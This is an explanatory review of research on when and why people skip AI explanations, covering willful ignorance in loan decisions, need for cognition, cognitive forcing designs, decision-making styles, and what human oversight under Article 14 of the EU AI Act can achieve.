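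An AI would also need to recognise an emotion before it could correct for it. Heart rates differed as expected between the anxious and happy groups, but the researchers could not reliably identify emotions from facial expressions. Some participants held their heads at an awkward angle, and many showed little expression. This is another reason for caution about the later Flobi results, although those relied on different software.

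In Lammert's anger experiment, half of the participants read an instruction to stay neutral and approach the experiment objectively and analytically. They read it before the procedure to make them angry. According to the dissertation, these participants relied on the AI more than the others, and reliance appeared to be highest when the instruction came with an explanation.

Richter and colleagues describe the same experiment differently, saying that the instruction changed people's emotions but was not strong enough to correct their decisions. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. Lammert assessed participants' attitude to risk before making them angry. If the AI's suggestions were based on that assessment, people who followed them more closely should have made choices closer to those they would have made when calm.

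An instruction to think analytically should also help an angry loan officer reject bad advice, which the lottery task can't test.

### How much rests on one laboratory

The table shows how far each of the main claims has support beyond the experiment that first produced it.

| Claim | Original evidence | Further support |
|---|---|---|
| Aroused people follow advice more when it comes with a short justification | Thommes and colleagues | Partial: Lammert's angry participants did so too, but there was no calm group |
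| People follow advice least at moderate arousal | Pape, Lammert and Thommes, 73 people | None yet |
| Emotional reactions go with poorer understanding | Richter and colleagues, 24 people | The link was weaker in an enlarged sample of 43 |
| Fear makes people accept a wrong explanation | Richter and colleagues, 24 people | The gap shrank in the enlarged sample |
| Soothing words improve people's mood | Jin and colleagues, 270 people | None yet |

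The claim about short justifications has the best support, but both experiments come from the same German project and use the same lottery task. Choosing a lottery is a matter of how much risk a person likes, so the results may not apply to decisions such as lending, where a loan officer checks an applicant's file to judge whether the applicant will repay.

Even the method of producing emotions has had mixed results. Reliving a happy or frightening event changed people's feelings as intended in both studies by Schütze and colleagues. But after a similar procedure in the enlarged Flobi experiment, the happy group felt no better than the frightened group. Another laboratory could run a stronger test by giving frightened, angry and calm people a task with right and wrong answers and recording which explanations they read.

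## When do people avoid explanations on purpose?

People sometimes leave an explanation unopened because they would rather not know what is in it. Suppose the bank pays the loan officer a bonus whenever a borrower repays, and she suspects the software marks women down. If she opens the explanation and finds that it does, she must either risk some of her bonus or knowingly go along with discrimination. By not opening it, she can follow the software's advice and tell herself she didn't know.

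Researchers use the term "willful ignorance" for declining free information because it would make a self-serving choice harder to justify. Deciding that an explanation isn't worth the time is different.

### Declining to find out who loses

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), described in Spiekermann's *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013). Each participant chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. Option A gave the participant $6 and the stranger $1, while option B gave them $5 each. When participants could see all the amounts, 74% chose the equal split.

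Other participants could see only their own payoffs, $6 for A and $5 for B. They knew there was a 50% chance that the stranger's payoffs were the same as before, and a 50% chance that they were reversed, in which case A was better for both people. They could find out for free by clicking a button. Yet 44% did not click, and 86% of that group took the $6. Among people who clicked and learned that A would leave the stranger with $1, only 25% took the $6.

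Dana and colleagues concluded that some people act fairly when the situation is clear but use ignorance as an excuse when they can. Larson and Capra confirmed the findings in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009), using a double-blind experiment designed to hide each person's choices even from the experimenters. Their result suggests that people were protecting their opinion of themselves as well as their reputation.

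Spiekermann mentions the more charitable interpretation that some people believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. But Spiekermann also argues that people have a duty to find out the facts when doing so is easy and could lead them to act better. A loan officer who can learn with one click why the software rejected someone seems to have that duty.

Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *Ignorance by choice*, which combined the results of similar experiments, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect someone else. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when everyone received it.

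### Other reasons for not looking

Vu and colleagues interpret their results as consistent with people looking for excuses. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) argues that this conclusion is premature. A participant who doesn't click the button knows only that A pays her more than B, so she has no reason to choose B. She will make the selfish choice even if she skipped the button because she was bored.

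To separate the possible motives, tho Pesch and colleagues had 878 people recruited online make three kinds of choice over about ten days. Participants made each choice once with all the payoffs visible and once with some hidden behind a button.

| Choice | Plausible reasons for not looking | Did not look | Change in choices when people could avoid looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| More money for themselves or for a charity | Seeking an excuse, disliking hard choices, inattention | 22.5% | 12.1 points |
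| A fairer split between two charities or a larger total | Disliking hard choices, inattention | 20.4% | 12.5 points |
| Two charities, with one option plainly better | Inattention | 13.5% | 5.7 points |

People avoided information about as often when they were dividing money between two charities as when their own money was at stake. They had nothing to gain from the charity choices, so they could not have been looking for an excuse to be selfish.

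The researchers then compared what each person did in the three choices. Of the decisions to stay ignorant when people's own money was at stake, 33% came from people who never looked, which suggests inattention. Another 19% came from people who looked only when one option was plainly better, which suggests that they disliked making trade-offs. About 41% came from people who stayed ignorant only when their own money was at stake. But many of them also chose selfishly when they could see the consequences, so they don't seem to have needed an excuse. Only 21 of the 41 percentage points came from people in this group who were generous when they could see the consequences.

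These percentages are approximate. Participants made each choice only once in each form, so one careless choice could put someone in the wrong category. They also avoided information much less often than the 40% in the meta-analysis. Still, the results show that an unopened explanation is weak evidence of a guilty conscience. To find out whether people are avoiding what an explanation might reveal, researchers need to vary what it could reveal while keeping everything else the same.

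### Wanting the score but not the reasons

For *Preference for Explainable AI*, the Harvard economist Alex Chan (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with real loans. Rand (2026) reports in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough* that 2,512 people recruited online acted as loan officers for a private US lender. They reviewed pairs of $10,000 loan requests from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses, and saw details such as each borrower's income, family size, race and gender. An AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the safer loan, or override it and approve both.

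Under the plan Chan registered before the experiment, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), if the researchers picked a participant's response at random, that response alone would determine whether the two borrowers got their loans. The analysis excluded anyone who failed a question about this rule. Some participants automatically received an explanation of the AI's prediction, some never received one, and others could choose. Those with a choice might also get a hint that the AI could have used financial factors, or that it could have used demographic ones.

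Participants' bonuses also differed. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, one group received a fixed 50 cents, while the other received $1 if the loan was repaid. The second group had a financial reason to follow the AI, and so a reason to avoid learning anything that would make them uncomfortable about following it.

About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations, according to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of a December 2025 version of the paper. The repayment group was more likely than the fixed-bonus group to ask for the scores, but less likely to ask for the explanations. Altiorem puts the gap for explanations at 8.8 percentage points. The gap was about 10 points in a condition that presented the explanation as a way to check for unfairness.

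This emphasis on fairness may have discouraged some people from looking. Linh Vu, who led the meta-analysis, warns that moralistic language encourages willful ignorance by threatening people's self-image, though she says this needs more systematic testing.

Some participants saw explanations showing that the AI had counted race and gender against one of two borrowers. According to Altiorem, this made people 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Most people who saw the explanations therefore still did not move towards equal treatment.

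### What the phone numbers showed

In one version of the experiment, Chan removed the borrowers' race and gender and told participants instead whether each borrower's phone number was odd or even. The two bonus groups then avoided explanations at almost the same rate. The difference between them also shrank when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial.

The phone numbers help to rule out effort as the cause. Participants still had a loan decision to make, a bonus to earn and an explanation they could open. If the repayment group had wanted to avoid extra reading, or had distrusted AI explanations in general, they should have avoided these explanations more often than the fixed-bonus group too. Altiorem also reports that the results held when Chan accounted for how accurate participants expected the AI to be.

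Indifference is harder to rule out. Someone who cares only about the bonus has little use for an explanation, because the score already shows which borrower is safer. Someone on a fixed bonus is freer to consider fairness, and may open the explanation to check for discrimination. When the only personal detail is a phone number, there is no discrimination to check for, so the fixed-bonus group loses its extra reason to look and the difference between the groups disappears. On this account, the groups differ because the fixed-bonus group is more curious about fairness, not because the repayment group is avoiding the explanation on purpose.

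To tell the two accounts apart, we would need to know how people in the repayment group would have acted if they had seen the explanation. Willful ignorance would mean that some of them would have given up part of their expected bonus, and indifference that they would have followed the AI anyway. The 7.4-point change shows that the information mattered to some participants, but it might not have changed the decisions of those who chose not to look. Tho Pesch and colleagues could compare each person's choices with and without full information, and found that many people who avoided it would have been selfish even with it.

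The comparison between conditions is also less precise than the overall result. Chan's plan divided about 2,500 people among at least six versions of the loan task. If a version had 200 people on each type of bonus, a 10-point difference between the bonus types would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points. Showing that the difference was larger in one version than in another would require even more people.

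### Does ignorance work as an excuse?

In another part of the experiment, participants could punish people who had followed a biased recommendation for their own benefit. Chan's plan allowed them to take away up to $10 of another person's bonus, paying one cent for each dollar they removed. They made this choice for three kinds of decision-maker: one who knew that the AI had taken race into account, one who didn't know, and one who could have found out but chose not to.

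According to Altiorem, penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had influenced the AI. So participants didn't accept chosen ignorance as a good excuse from others. Not looking may still help people feel better about themselves, or avoid blame when nobody knows they had the chance to look. Punishing also cost participants very little, so they may have done it more freely than a manager would.

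People need an excuse only if they think they are doing something wrong. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* argues that where people don't regard taking a bribe as a serious offence, they have less reason to avoid learning about the harm it causes. A loan officer who thinks it is acceptable to use gender to predict repayment could likewise read the whole explanation without discomfort.

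### From online participants to loan officers

Chan's participants made decisions that affected real borrowers, which makes the experiment more realistic than one with imaginary loans. But they were not professional lenders, and a $1 bonus is very different from a salary. They had no manager or career at the bank, and no reason to expect anyone to ask why they had ignored an explanation.

These differences could affect the results in either direction. A professional has more money at stake, so she may be more tempted to avoid the explanation. She may also worry that a record of her opening it would prove she knew about the discrimination. But she could get into trouble for not checking, and she may feel a responsibility for applicants that someone doing a short online task does not.

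The risk scores were also unusually clear. One borrower scored below 10% and the other above 90%, so participants hardly needed an explanation to tell which loan was safer. A loan officer often has to decide about a borrower with a score in between, where an explanation could help her earn her bonus as well as reveal discrimination. That would give her a stronger motive to look at it.

### Undervaluing an explanation by mistake

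People can also turn down a helpful explanation when they have no moral reason to avoid it. Chan tested this in a separate experiment, registered as *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), with a planned sample of 1,000. Participants guessed whether a past loan applicant, whom an AI had labelled "high risk", had repaid or defaulted, and could earn a bonus for a correct guess. They could buy a one-line explanation that named the main feature behind the label.

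To measure how much participants valued the explanation, Chan asked for the most they would pay for it. A computer then drew a price at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much bought the explanation at the drawn price. Participants did best by stating their true value, because their offer affected whether they bought the explanation but not the price they paid.

Participants then received a private note about the applicant's two-year employment gap. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant that the person had lost a job, but this applicant had been on an accredited training programme. After reading the note, participants said again how much they would pay for the explanation.

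The note should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants needed it to find out whether the employment gap was the main reason for the label. If it was, the AI had misunderstood the applicant and the label was unreliable. If the main reason was something else, such as heavy debts, the label still deserved attention.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a "high risk" label normally means an 80% chance of default, whatever the reason for the label. If the label depends mainly on the gap, and the gap was really for training, the chance is only 30%. Before seeing the explanation, the participant thinks there is a 50% chance that the gap was the main reason.

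| What the participant has | Best guess | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Default | 80% |
| Label and explanation | Default | 80% |
| Label and note | Default | 55% |
| Label, note and explanation | Repaid if the gap was the main reason, otherwise default | 75% |

Without the note, the explanation never changes her guess, so its only value is satisfying her curiosity. With the note, the explanation raises her chance of being right from 55% to 75%. If a correct guess earns $1, she should be willing to pay up to 20 cents for the explanation.

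But participants did the opposite. After receiving the note, they were willing to pay 25.6% less. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only among people who had been shown step by step how the note and the explanation worked together. Chan describes this as a failure of contingent reasoning, which means working out what to do in each of several possible situations before knowing which is real. People may have thought they needed the AI's explanation less because they now knew the truth about the gap.

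Everyone named a price before seeing the note and again afterwards, so some people may have offered less the second time because they had lost interest. That can't be the only reason, since people who saw the worked example answered in the same order and offered more. However, the example may also have hinted that the researchers thought the explanation was worth buying. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* cites several other studies in which people reasoned better when the way a problem was presented drew attention to every possibility, which makes Chan's interpretation more plausible.

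The loan officer with the out-of-date balance could easily make this mistake. Once she has seen the new bank statement, she might decide that she doesn't need the software's reasons because she has better information. But unless she reads them, she can't tell whether the "high risk" label came from the old balance or from another problem. A bonus for good decisions might not help, because she already believes she is making one.

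### Moral advice with and without reasons

Chan's participants could decide whether to open an explanation. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) instead put the reasons directly in front of some participants. They asked people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Before answering, participants read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw several sentences of argument. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor", although ChatGPT had written all of it.

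The analysis covered 1,269 people. The table shows how many thought it would be right to push the stranger.

| Source and form of advice | Advised to sacrifice one | Advised not to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

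The advice had a very large effect, but people were no more likely to follow it when it came with an argument. The groups were big enough that a large benefit from the arguments is unlikely, but a small one is possible. People did notice the arguments. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with an argument (3.95) than without one (3.29).

Krügel and colleagues think people follow such advice because it offers an easy way out of a moral dilemma, relieving them of some of the burden of choosing between two bad outcomes. People then find reasons to justify what they have done. Among those who followed advice with an argument, people who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it as more plausible than people who thought the same words came from a moral advisor (4.31 compared with 3.79). They also gave ChatGPT less moral authority. The researchers suggest that people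 made up for this by persuading themselves that its advice was sensible.

This fits the finding by tho Pesch and colleagues that some people seem to avoid information to spare themselves a difficult trade-off. But Krügel and colleagues didn't test the idea directly. They used only one dilemma and didn't measure whether people found it distressing or felt better after reading the advice. Participants may have had no firm opinion about an unfamiliar problem and gone along with the last thing they read. The arguments may also have been too weak to add much, since ChatGPT wrote them in December 2022 and they covered a well-known dilemma in a few sentences.

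If people follow advice in order to escape a dilemma, the advice should influence them much less when a moral question has an obvious answer. Following it should also leave them feeling better than people who had to decide alone. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, mood declined similarly in all groups, which is some evidence against this second prediction.

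## Do some people read more than others, and can the rest be made to?

Two loan officers with the same workload, bonus and software may still treat the software's explanations differently, perhaps because one of them enjoys thinking more. Psychologists call this enjoyment of thinking "need for cognition" and measure it with a questionnaire. Cau and Spano used a six-item version in their loan experiment, in which people rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. One statement is, roughly, that they like being responsible for something that takes a lot of thought. Another is that they don't think for fun, and agreeing with it lowers their score. Researchers usually split participants at the median score and compare the "high" half with the "low" half.

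High scorers should be more likely to read AI explanations, because people who enjoy thinking find reading less of an effort (a lower c in the cost-benefit inequality) or more rewarding in itself (a higher k). *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites research on advertising, health messages and web use in which high scorers looked for more information and thought about it more deeply. Low scorers relied more on surface cues, such as a famous source or an attractive page. A low-scoring officer may therefore be more easily reassured just by seeing that the AI gave reasons.

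The score is a rough guide, because people rate themselves and may like to think of themselves as thinkers. Splitting people into high and low groups at the median makes it rougher. In Cau and Spano's experiment the median was 3.5, so people whose ratings averaged 3.33 and 3.67 ended up in opposite groups. The same person could also count as high in one sample and low in another.

### Three ways to make people think first

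Buçinca and colleagues asked whether an interface could get people to think about AI advice when they might not choose to. They borrowed the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, where doctors may work through a checklist or rule out an alternative before making a diagnosis.

In their experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, suggested a swap. It explained its suggestion by listing the ingredients it had recognised and estimating how much carbohydrate each of four replacements would cut and how similar each would taste.

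When the AI was wrong, it had missed the main source of carbohydrate. With a plate of chicken, broccoli and rice, for example, it might have missed the rice and suggested replacing the broccoli. Anyone who compared the list of ingredients with the photograph could have caught the mistake.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing designs added a step. In one, participants had to click a button to see the advice, and the researchers hoped they would take more interest in advice they had asked for. In another, participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, which was meant to make them want to know why the AI disagreed with them. In the third, they waited 30 seconds, supposedly while the AI processed the image, and the researchers hoped they would think of their own answer in that time.

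The three forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong. Participants chose the wrong ingredient it recommended 48% of the time, compared with 64% when the explanation appeared immediately, and they chose the right ingredient 27% of the time rather than 8%. But people who had no AI chose the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from the wrong advice. None of the three designs did significantly better than the others.

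Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference. Participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, a rough calculation suggests that when it was right, people were correct about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. Forcing may therefore also have led people to reject some good advice. A bank would have to decide whether catching more of the software's errors was worth rejecting more of its good advice.

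We can't tell from this experiment whether forcing made anyone read the explanations more carefully, because the researchers recorded decisions and ratings rather than reading. A participant who never clicked the button could not follow bad advice. One who had already chosen the rice might have kept that answer out of attachment, as some people seem to have in the Bremen drop-out experiment. The researchers also didn't report a group that had forcing but no explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed.

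Buçinca and colleagues predicted that people would dislike the designs that helped them most. Participants did rate the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. The main evidence for the prediction is that participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. That correlation might arise because the effective designs were unpleasant, but someone who trusts an AI will tend to follow its mistakes in any design.

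### Who gained from forcing?

The researchers worried that forcing might mostly help people who already liked to think, so they compared people who scored high and low on this trait. The table shows what each group did when the AI was wrong. The first figure in each pair is for explanations that appeared immediately, and the second is for forcing.

| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
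|---|---|---|
| Followed it to the wrong ingredient | 77%, then 57% | 50%, then 37% |
| Found the right ingredient | 8%, then 29% | 9%, then 26% |
| Found the right ingredient and the best replacement | 2%, then 11% | 3%, then 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing helped high scorers more. It significantly reduced their overreliance and significantly improved their performance on the full task, but neither effect was significant for low scorers. High scorers were already better at the task, choosing the best swap for 44% of all meals with AI help, compared with 23% for low scorers.

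If this finding is right, the people who most need help benefit least from forcing. A bank that introduced it would mainly improve the decisions of officers who were already good at the job, so an applicant's chances would depend even more on which officer got the file.

The evidence that the groups benefited unequally is weak, however. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when it is about the same size in both. Forcing reduced overreliance by 20 percentage points among high scorers and 13 among low scorers. Based on the standard errors in the paper, the margin of error for that seven-point difference is more than 20 points. The two groups' gains in finding the right ingredient were closer, at 21 and 17 points. High scorers gained more on the full task (nine points compared with three), but this difference could also be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues did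 not report a direct test of whether the gains differed.

When the explanation appeared immediately, high scorers followed the AI's wrong advice 77% of the time, compared with 50% for low scorers. Low scorers were still no better at finding the right ingredient, as they picked some other wrong ingredient in 38% of these cases, compared with 16% for high scorers. Low scorers may have paid less attention to the AI, or to the whole task. An officer who enjoys thinking and studies the software's reasons could therefore be more likely to follow its wrong advice than a colleague who barely looks at those reasons.

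High scorers trusted and liked the forcing designs less than explanations that appeared immediately (the trust ratings were 3.56 and 3.89), while low scorers rated the two about equally. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that low scorers might benefit from stricter forcing and be willing to accept it, but they did not test this.

### Why didn't later experiments find the same difference?

In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, with 288 participants, high and low scorers were about equally accurate and found the decisions about equally difficult. This held when the researchers used the full range of scores instead of splitting people at the median. Both groups ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last. Cau and Spano had also expected low scorers to care more about the prediction and less about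 the explanation.

The loan experiment's sample was large enough to detect a gap like the one in the meal experiment, where high scorers were ahead by 21 percentage points across all the meals. The estimate is precise enough that a gap of more than about six points is unlikely.

Cau and Spano's result doesn't contradict the claim about forcing, though, because their participants saw the explanations immediately, with no extra step. The experiment tested whether high scorers make better decisions in general, not whether they gain more from being made to think.

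The task may explain why high scorers had an advantage with meals but not with loans. Cau and Spano suggest that the loan decisions were too complex for people's enjoyment of thinking to make much difference. Participants had little experience of lending and had to consider 11 details about each applicant, as well as the AI's information and the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found no sign that need for cognition changed the effect of explanations in their hard mazes.

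Another possibility is that thinking harder about the loans didn't help much. Anyone who looks at the photograph can see the rice, but even someone who reads an applicant's file carefully may not be able to tell whether to approve the loan. Participants were right only about 52% of the time on average, and between 15% and 28% of the time when the AI was wrong. Neither a bonus nor an enjoyment of thinking can make up for such a low chance of finding the error. This explanation fits the maze results less well, because anyone who traced the path could find the mistake.

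Inattentive participants may also have widened the gap in the meal experiment. Buçinca and colleagues removed 49 people who, in more than 55% of the questions, had chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate, but they kept people just under that cutoff. Someone who clicks at random will also answer the questionnaire at random and score near the middle of the scale. If most people rate themselves above the middle, careless participants will end up in the "low" half. Some of the 21-point gap could then be a difference between people who were trying and people who weren't. Cau and Spano analysed only participants who had passed five attention checks.

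Need for cognition might matter more when people have to open the explanation themselves. Cau and Spano describe two experiments on music recommendations by Martijn Millecamp and colleagues. Explanations that users had to open made people with a low need for cognition more confident in their playlists and people with a high need for cognition less confident. When the explanations were always visible, need for cognition did not affect how people perceived them.

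Yet Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found no significant effect of need for cognition or two forms of curiosity on accuracy or overreliance. People in the experiment assessed job applicants, with explanations available on demand.

People who scored higher on one of the curiosity scales asked for the AI's help less often. They were also more confident, so they may have preferred to work out the answer themselves or thought they didn't need help. A manager who saw an officer rarely open the AI's advice could easily mistake this kind of curiosity for indifference. The analysis was exploratory, but it gives a reason not to assume that curious people will read the most explanations.

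Cau and Spano list other recent experiments, on dating works of art and on exercise recommendations (the latter by Buçinca and other colleagues), in which need for cognition did not reliably predict accuracy, learning or reliance. This was true of some experiments with forcing and some without it.

### When an explanation misleads people who like to think

Another analysis suggests that the explanation that works best for low scorers could work worst for high scorers. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) combined data from 242 participants in their loan and job-application experiments and compared feature importance explanations, which they call local, with explanations of the model's general rules. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, local explanations reduced overreliance among low scorers but increased it among high scorers.

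The researchers suggest that concrete details help low scorers resist bad advice. High scorers may think more about the same details and convince themselves that the AI is right. This would also fit the meal experiment, where high scorers followed wrong advice more often than low scorers did. If so, getting people to engage with an explanation could make them more likely to follow wrong advice when the explanation makes a mistake look reasonable.

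The result needs confirmation before anyone acts on it. It depends on only 133 decisions and is barely statistically significant (p = .041). The percentages in the paper's text also don't match its statistical model, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size. And because the analysis reused data from earlier experiments, including the loan experiment that had found no difference in accuracy, it isn't independent evidence of a link between need for cognition and the use of explanations.

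### People who would rather not decide

Most of these experiments measured decisions, so they could have missed differences in what people read. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) recorded how long people spent on an AI's explanations, and used a different questionnaire, which measures how people cope with the stress of deciding. Vigilant people gather information and compare the options before choosing. People prone to "buckpassing" leave decisions to others when they can, and would agree, for example, that somebody who knows more should decide for them.

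The researchers asked 810 online volunteers to judge whether statements about food were facts or myths. To make the task feel more serious, they told the volunteers to imagine that their answers would go into a pamphlet for a children's health organisation. For each statement, the volunteers could choose to see ChatGPT's verdict and its explanation. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance.

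More vigilant people spent longer on the explanations. People with a stronger tendency to leave decisions to others were more likely to open ChatGPT's verdict, but they spent less time on its explanations and said they relied on ChatGPT more. A bank that counted only how often its officers asked for the software's advice might therefore mistake the officers least interested in the reasons for the most engaged.

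Mei and colleagues conclude that buckpassers are more vulnerable to misinformation from an AI. This is plausible, but time spent on an explanation and self-reported reliance don't measure how many wrong verdicts a person accepted. The volunteers also knew they would learn about their decision-making style at the end, so they may have been more interested in their own thinking than most employees are.

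These styles are probably easier to change than a personality trait. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, whose theory Mei and colleagues used, held that everyone can use all of them, though most people favour one. An officer who is vigilant about ordinary applications might pass the buck when a large loan frightens her. In that case, making the decision less stressful might increase how much she reads more than selecting officers for their personality would.

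### Leaving part of the explanation out

Cognitive forcing can be done without delaying the AI's advice. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tested partial explanations as a way of getting people more involved. In one experiment, 264 people tried to find the shortest path through a network whose links had different values. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Participants saw the AI's suggestion with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions.

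A partial explanation might give the loan officer the account balance as the main reason for the "high risk" label but leave her to look up the amount. When she did, she would find the new bank statement. This could work well because the answer is in the file. People could also check the answers in both experimental tasks, by adding up the values along a path or comparing a sentence with what they know of grammar. A partial explanation might help much less with a decision that nobody can check.

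People's performance in these experiments also varied with need for cognition and task difficulty. This is a reason to keep measuring need for cognition in tests of forcing, even though it has predicted little in some other experiments.

We know little about whether any kind of forcing keeps working. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested such methods within a single session. Participants in the meal experiment used each design for only 13 meals. A 30-second wait may make an officer think about her first application, but by the hundredth she may check her phone instead. In a two-step workflow, she could learn to enter any answer just to see the software's advice. A 15-minute experiment would probably be too short to detect either form of habituation.

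### Are traits a good enough guide for designers?

The evidence doesn't yet justify giving people different explanations according to their personality. Need for cognition was associated with a large difference in performance in the meal experiment, but not in the loan or on-demand experiments. The finding that local explanations help one group and mislead the other is based on little data. Vigilance and buckpassing seem more promising as predictors of reading, but researchers would need to show that designs tailored to them improve decisions.

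Even a real relationship might be too weak to use. Suppose a bank wanted to give forcing only to the half of its officers who read explanations least carefully, and tried to identify them with a questionnaire. If both scores and careful reading follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance that the questionnaire puts an officer in the correct half is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. The correlations in the table are invented for illustration.

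| Correlation between score and careful reading | Officers in the correct half |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the bank would give the wrong design to four officers in ten. That might be acceptable if the worst result was an unnecessary wait. But if local explanations mislead people who like to think, giving an officer the wrong design could make her decisions worse. Officers who knew what the questionnaire was for could also give whatever answers would spare them the extra step.

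The meal experiment gives a bank little reason to restrict forcing to one group. Both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, and low scorers didn't seem to mind the extra step. The stronger objection to using forcing everywhere is that it may also make people reject good advice.

If a bank wants to treat some officers differently from others, it would do better to judge them by their behavior. Overreliance was a fairly stable habit in the alien-medicine experiment, and a bank could measure it by occasionally giving officers past applications that it knows the software got wrong. This would identify officers who miss errors, whether or not they enjoy puzzles, without singling out those who dislike puzzles but always check the bank statement.

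## Does human oversight of morally serious decisions work if explanations go unread?

A bank that has a loan officer review its software's recommendations relies on her to catch the software's mistakes. Courts, police forces and child-welfare agencies use people in the same way, often with more at stake than a loan. If these people leave many explanations unread, the safeguard is weaker than it looks. How much weaker depends on what else has to happen before someone corrects a mistake, and on whether people can spot the mistake without reading the explanation.

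### Three steps to correcting an error

For an explanation to correct an error, the officer must read it, reading it must reveal the error, and she must be willing and able to override the software. Suppose that she reads half of the explanations, that reading reveals 40% of the errors, and that she overrides the software in 80% of the cases where she finds one. These numbers are invented for illustration. The share of errors she corrects is then

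0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16

or 16%. If the software gives bad advice on 100 out of 1,000 applications, she corrects 16 of them and the other 84 go through.

If she read every explanation, the share of errors she stops would rise from 16% to 32%. Most errors would still get through, because reading reveals fewer than half of them. Removing every obstacle to an override would raise the share only to 20%.

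She may also overrule good advice. If she wrongly overturns 2% of the 900 sound recommendations, she creates 18 new mistakes, which is more than the 16 she corrects. The bank would then make slightly more mistakes with her than without her, although she might still prevent more harm than she causes if the errors she corrected were the serious ones.

The calculation wrongly treats the three steps as independent. People read least when the AI agrees with them, so the officer is least likely to read the explanation for an error that she would have made herself. When she does read it, she is also less likely to see anything wrong. The next table divides the software's errors into two equally common kinds. Averaged over both kinds, the figures for reading and for finding the error are still 50% and 40%.

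| | Error contradicts her view | Error matches her view |
|---|---|---|
| She reads the explanation | 80% | 20% |
| Reading reveals the error | 70% | 10% |
| She overrides the software | 80% | 80% |
| Share of errors corrected | 45% | 2% |

She now corrects 23% of errors, up from 16%, because she does most of her reading where it is most useful. But she corrects almost none of the errors that match her own view. If those made up 80% of all errors, she would correct 10% overall. This matters especially for discrimination, because an officer who shares the software's prejudice may not see the result as an error.

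The bank could easily misjudge how well its officers are doing. In a training exercise where officers had to study every explanation, it would find that reading reveals 40% of errors. In ordinary work, reading reveals 58%, because officers mostly choose to read explanations when they already suspect a mistake. Multiplying the three figures gives the right answer only if the bank measures each step in the cases that passed the previous step.

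Pay can discourage people from reading AI explanations. A loan officer whose bonus depends on repayment may skip explanations that would give her a reason to sacrifice some of that bonus.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply it in a form that enables overseers to do several things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

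| Step | What overseers must be able to do | What Article 14 leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output | Whether they read any explanation |
| Finding the error | Understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly | Whether each recommendation comes with reasons |
| Overriding | Disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system | Whether an override costs them time, money or their manager's goodwill |

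Article 14 of the EU AI Act is one of the few legal provisions that name automation bias, but knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. An officer with forty files waiting may know that people trust software too readily and still decide that an explanation isn't worth her time.

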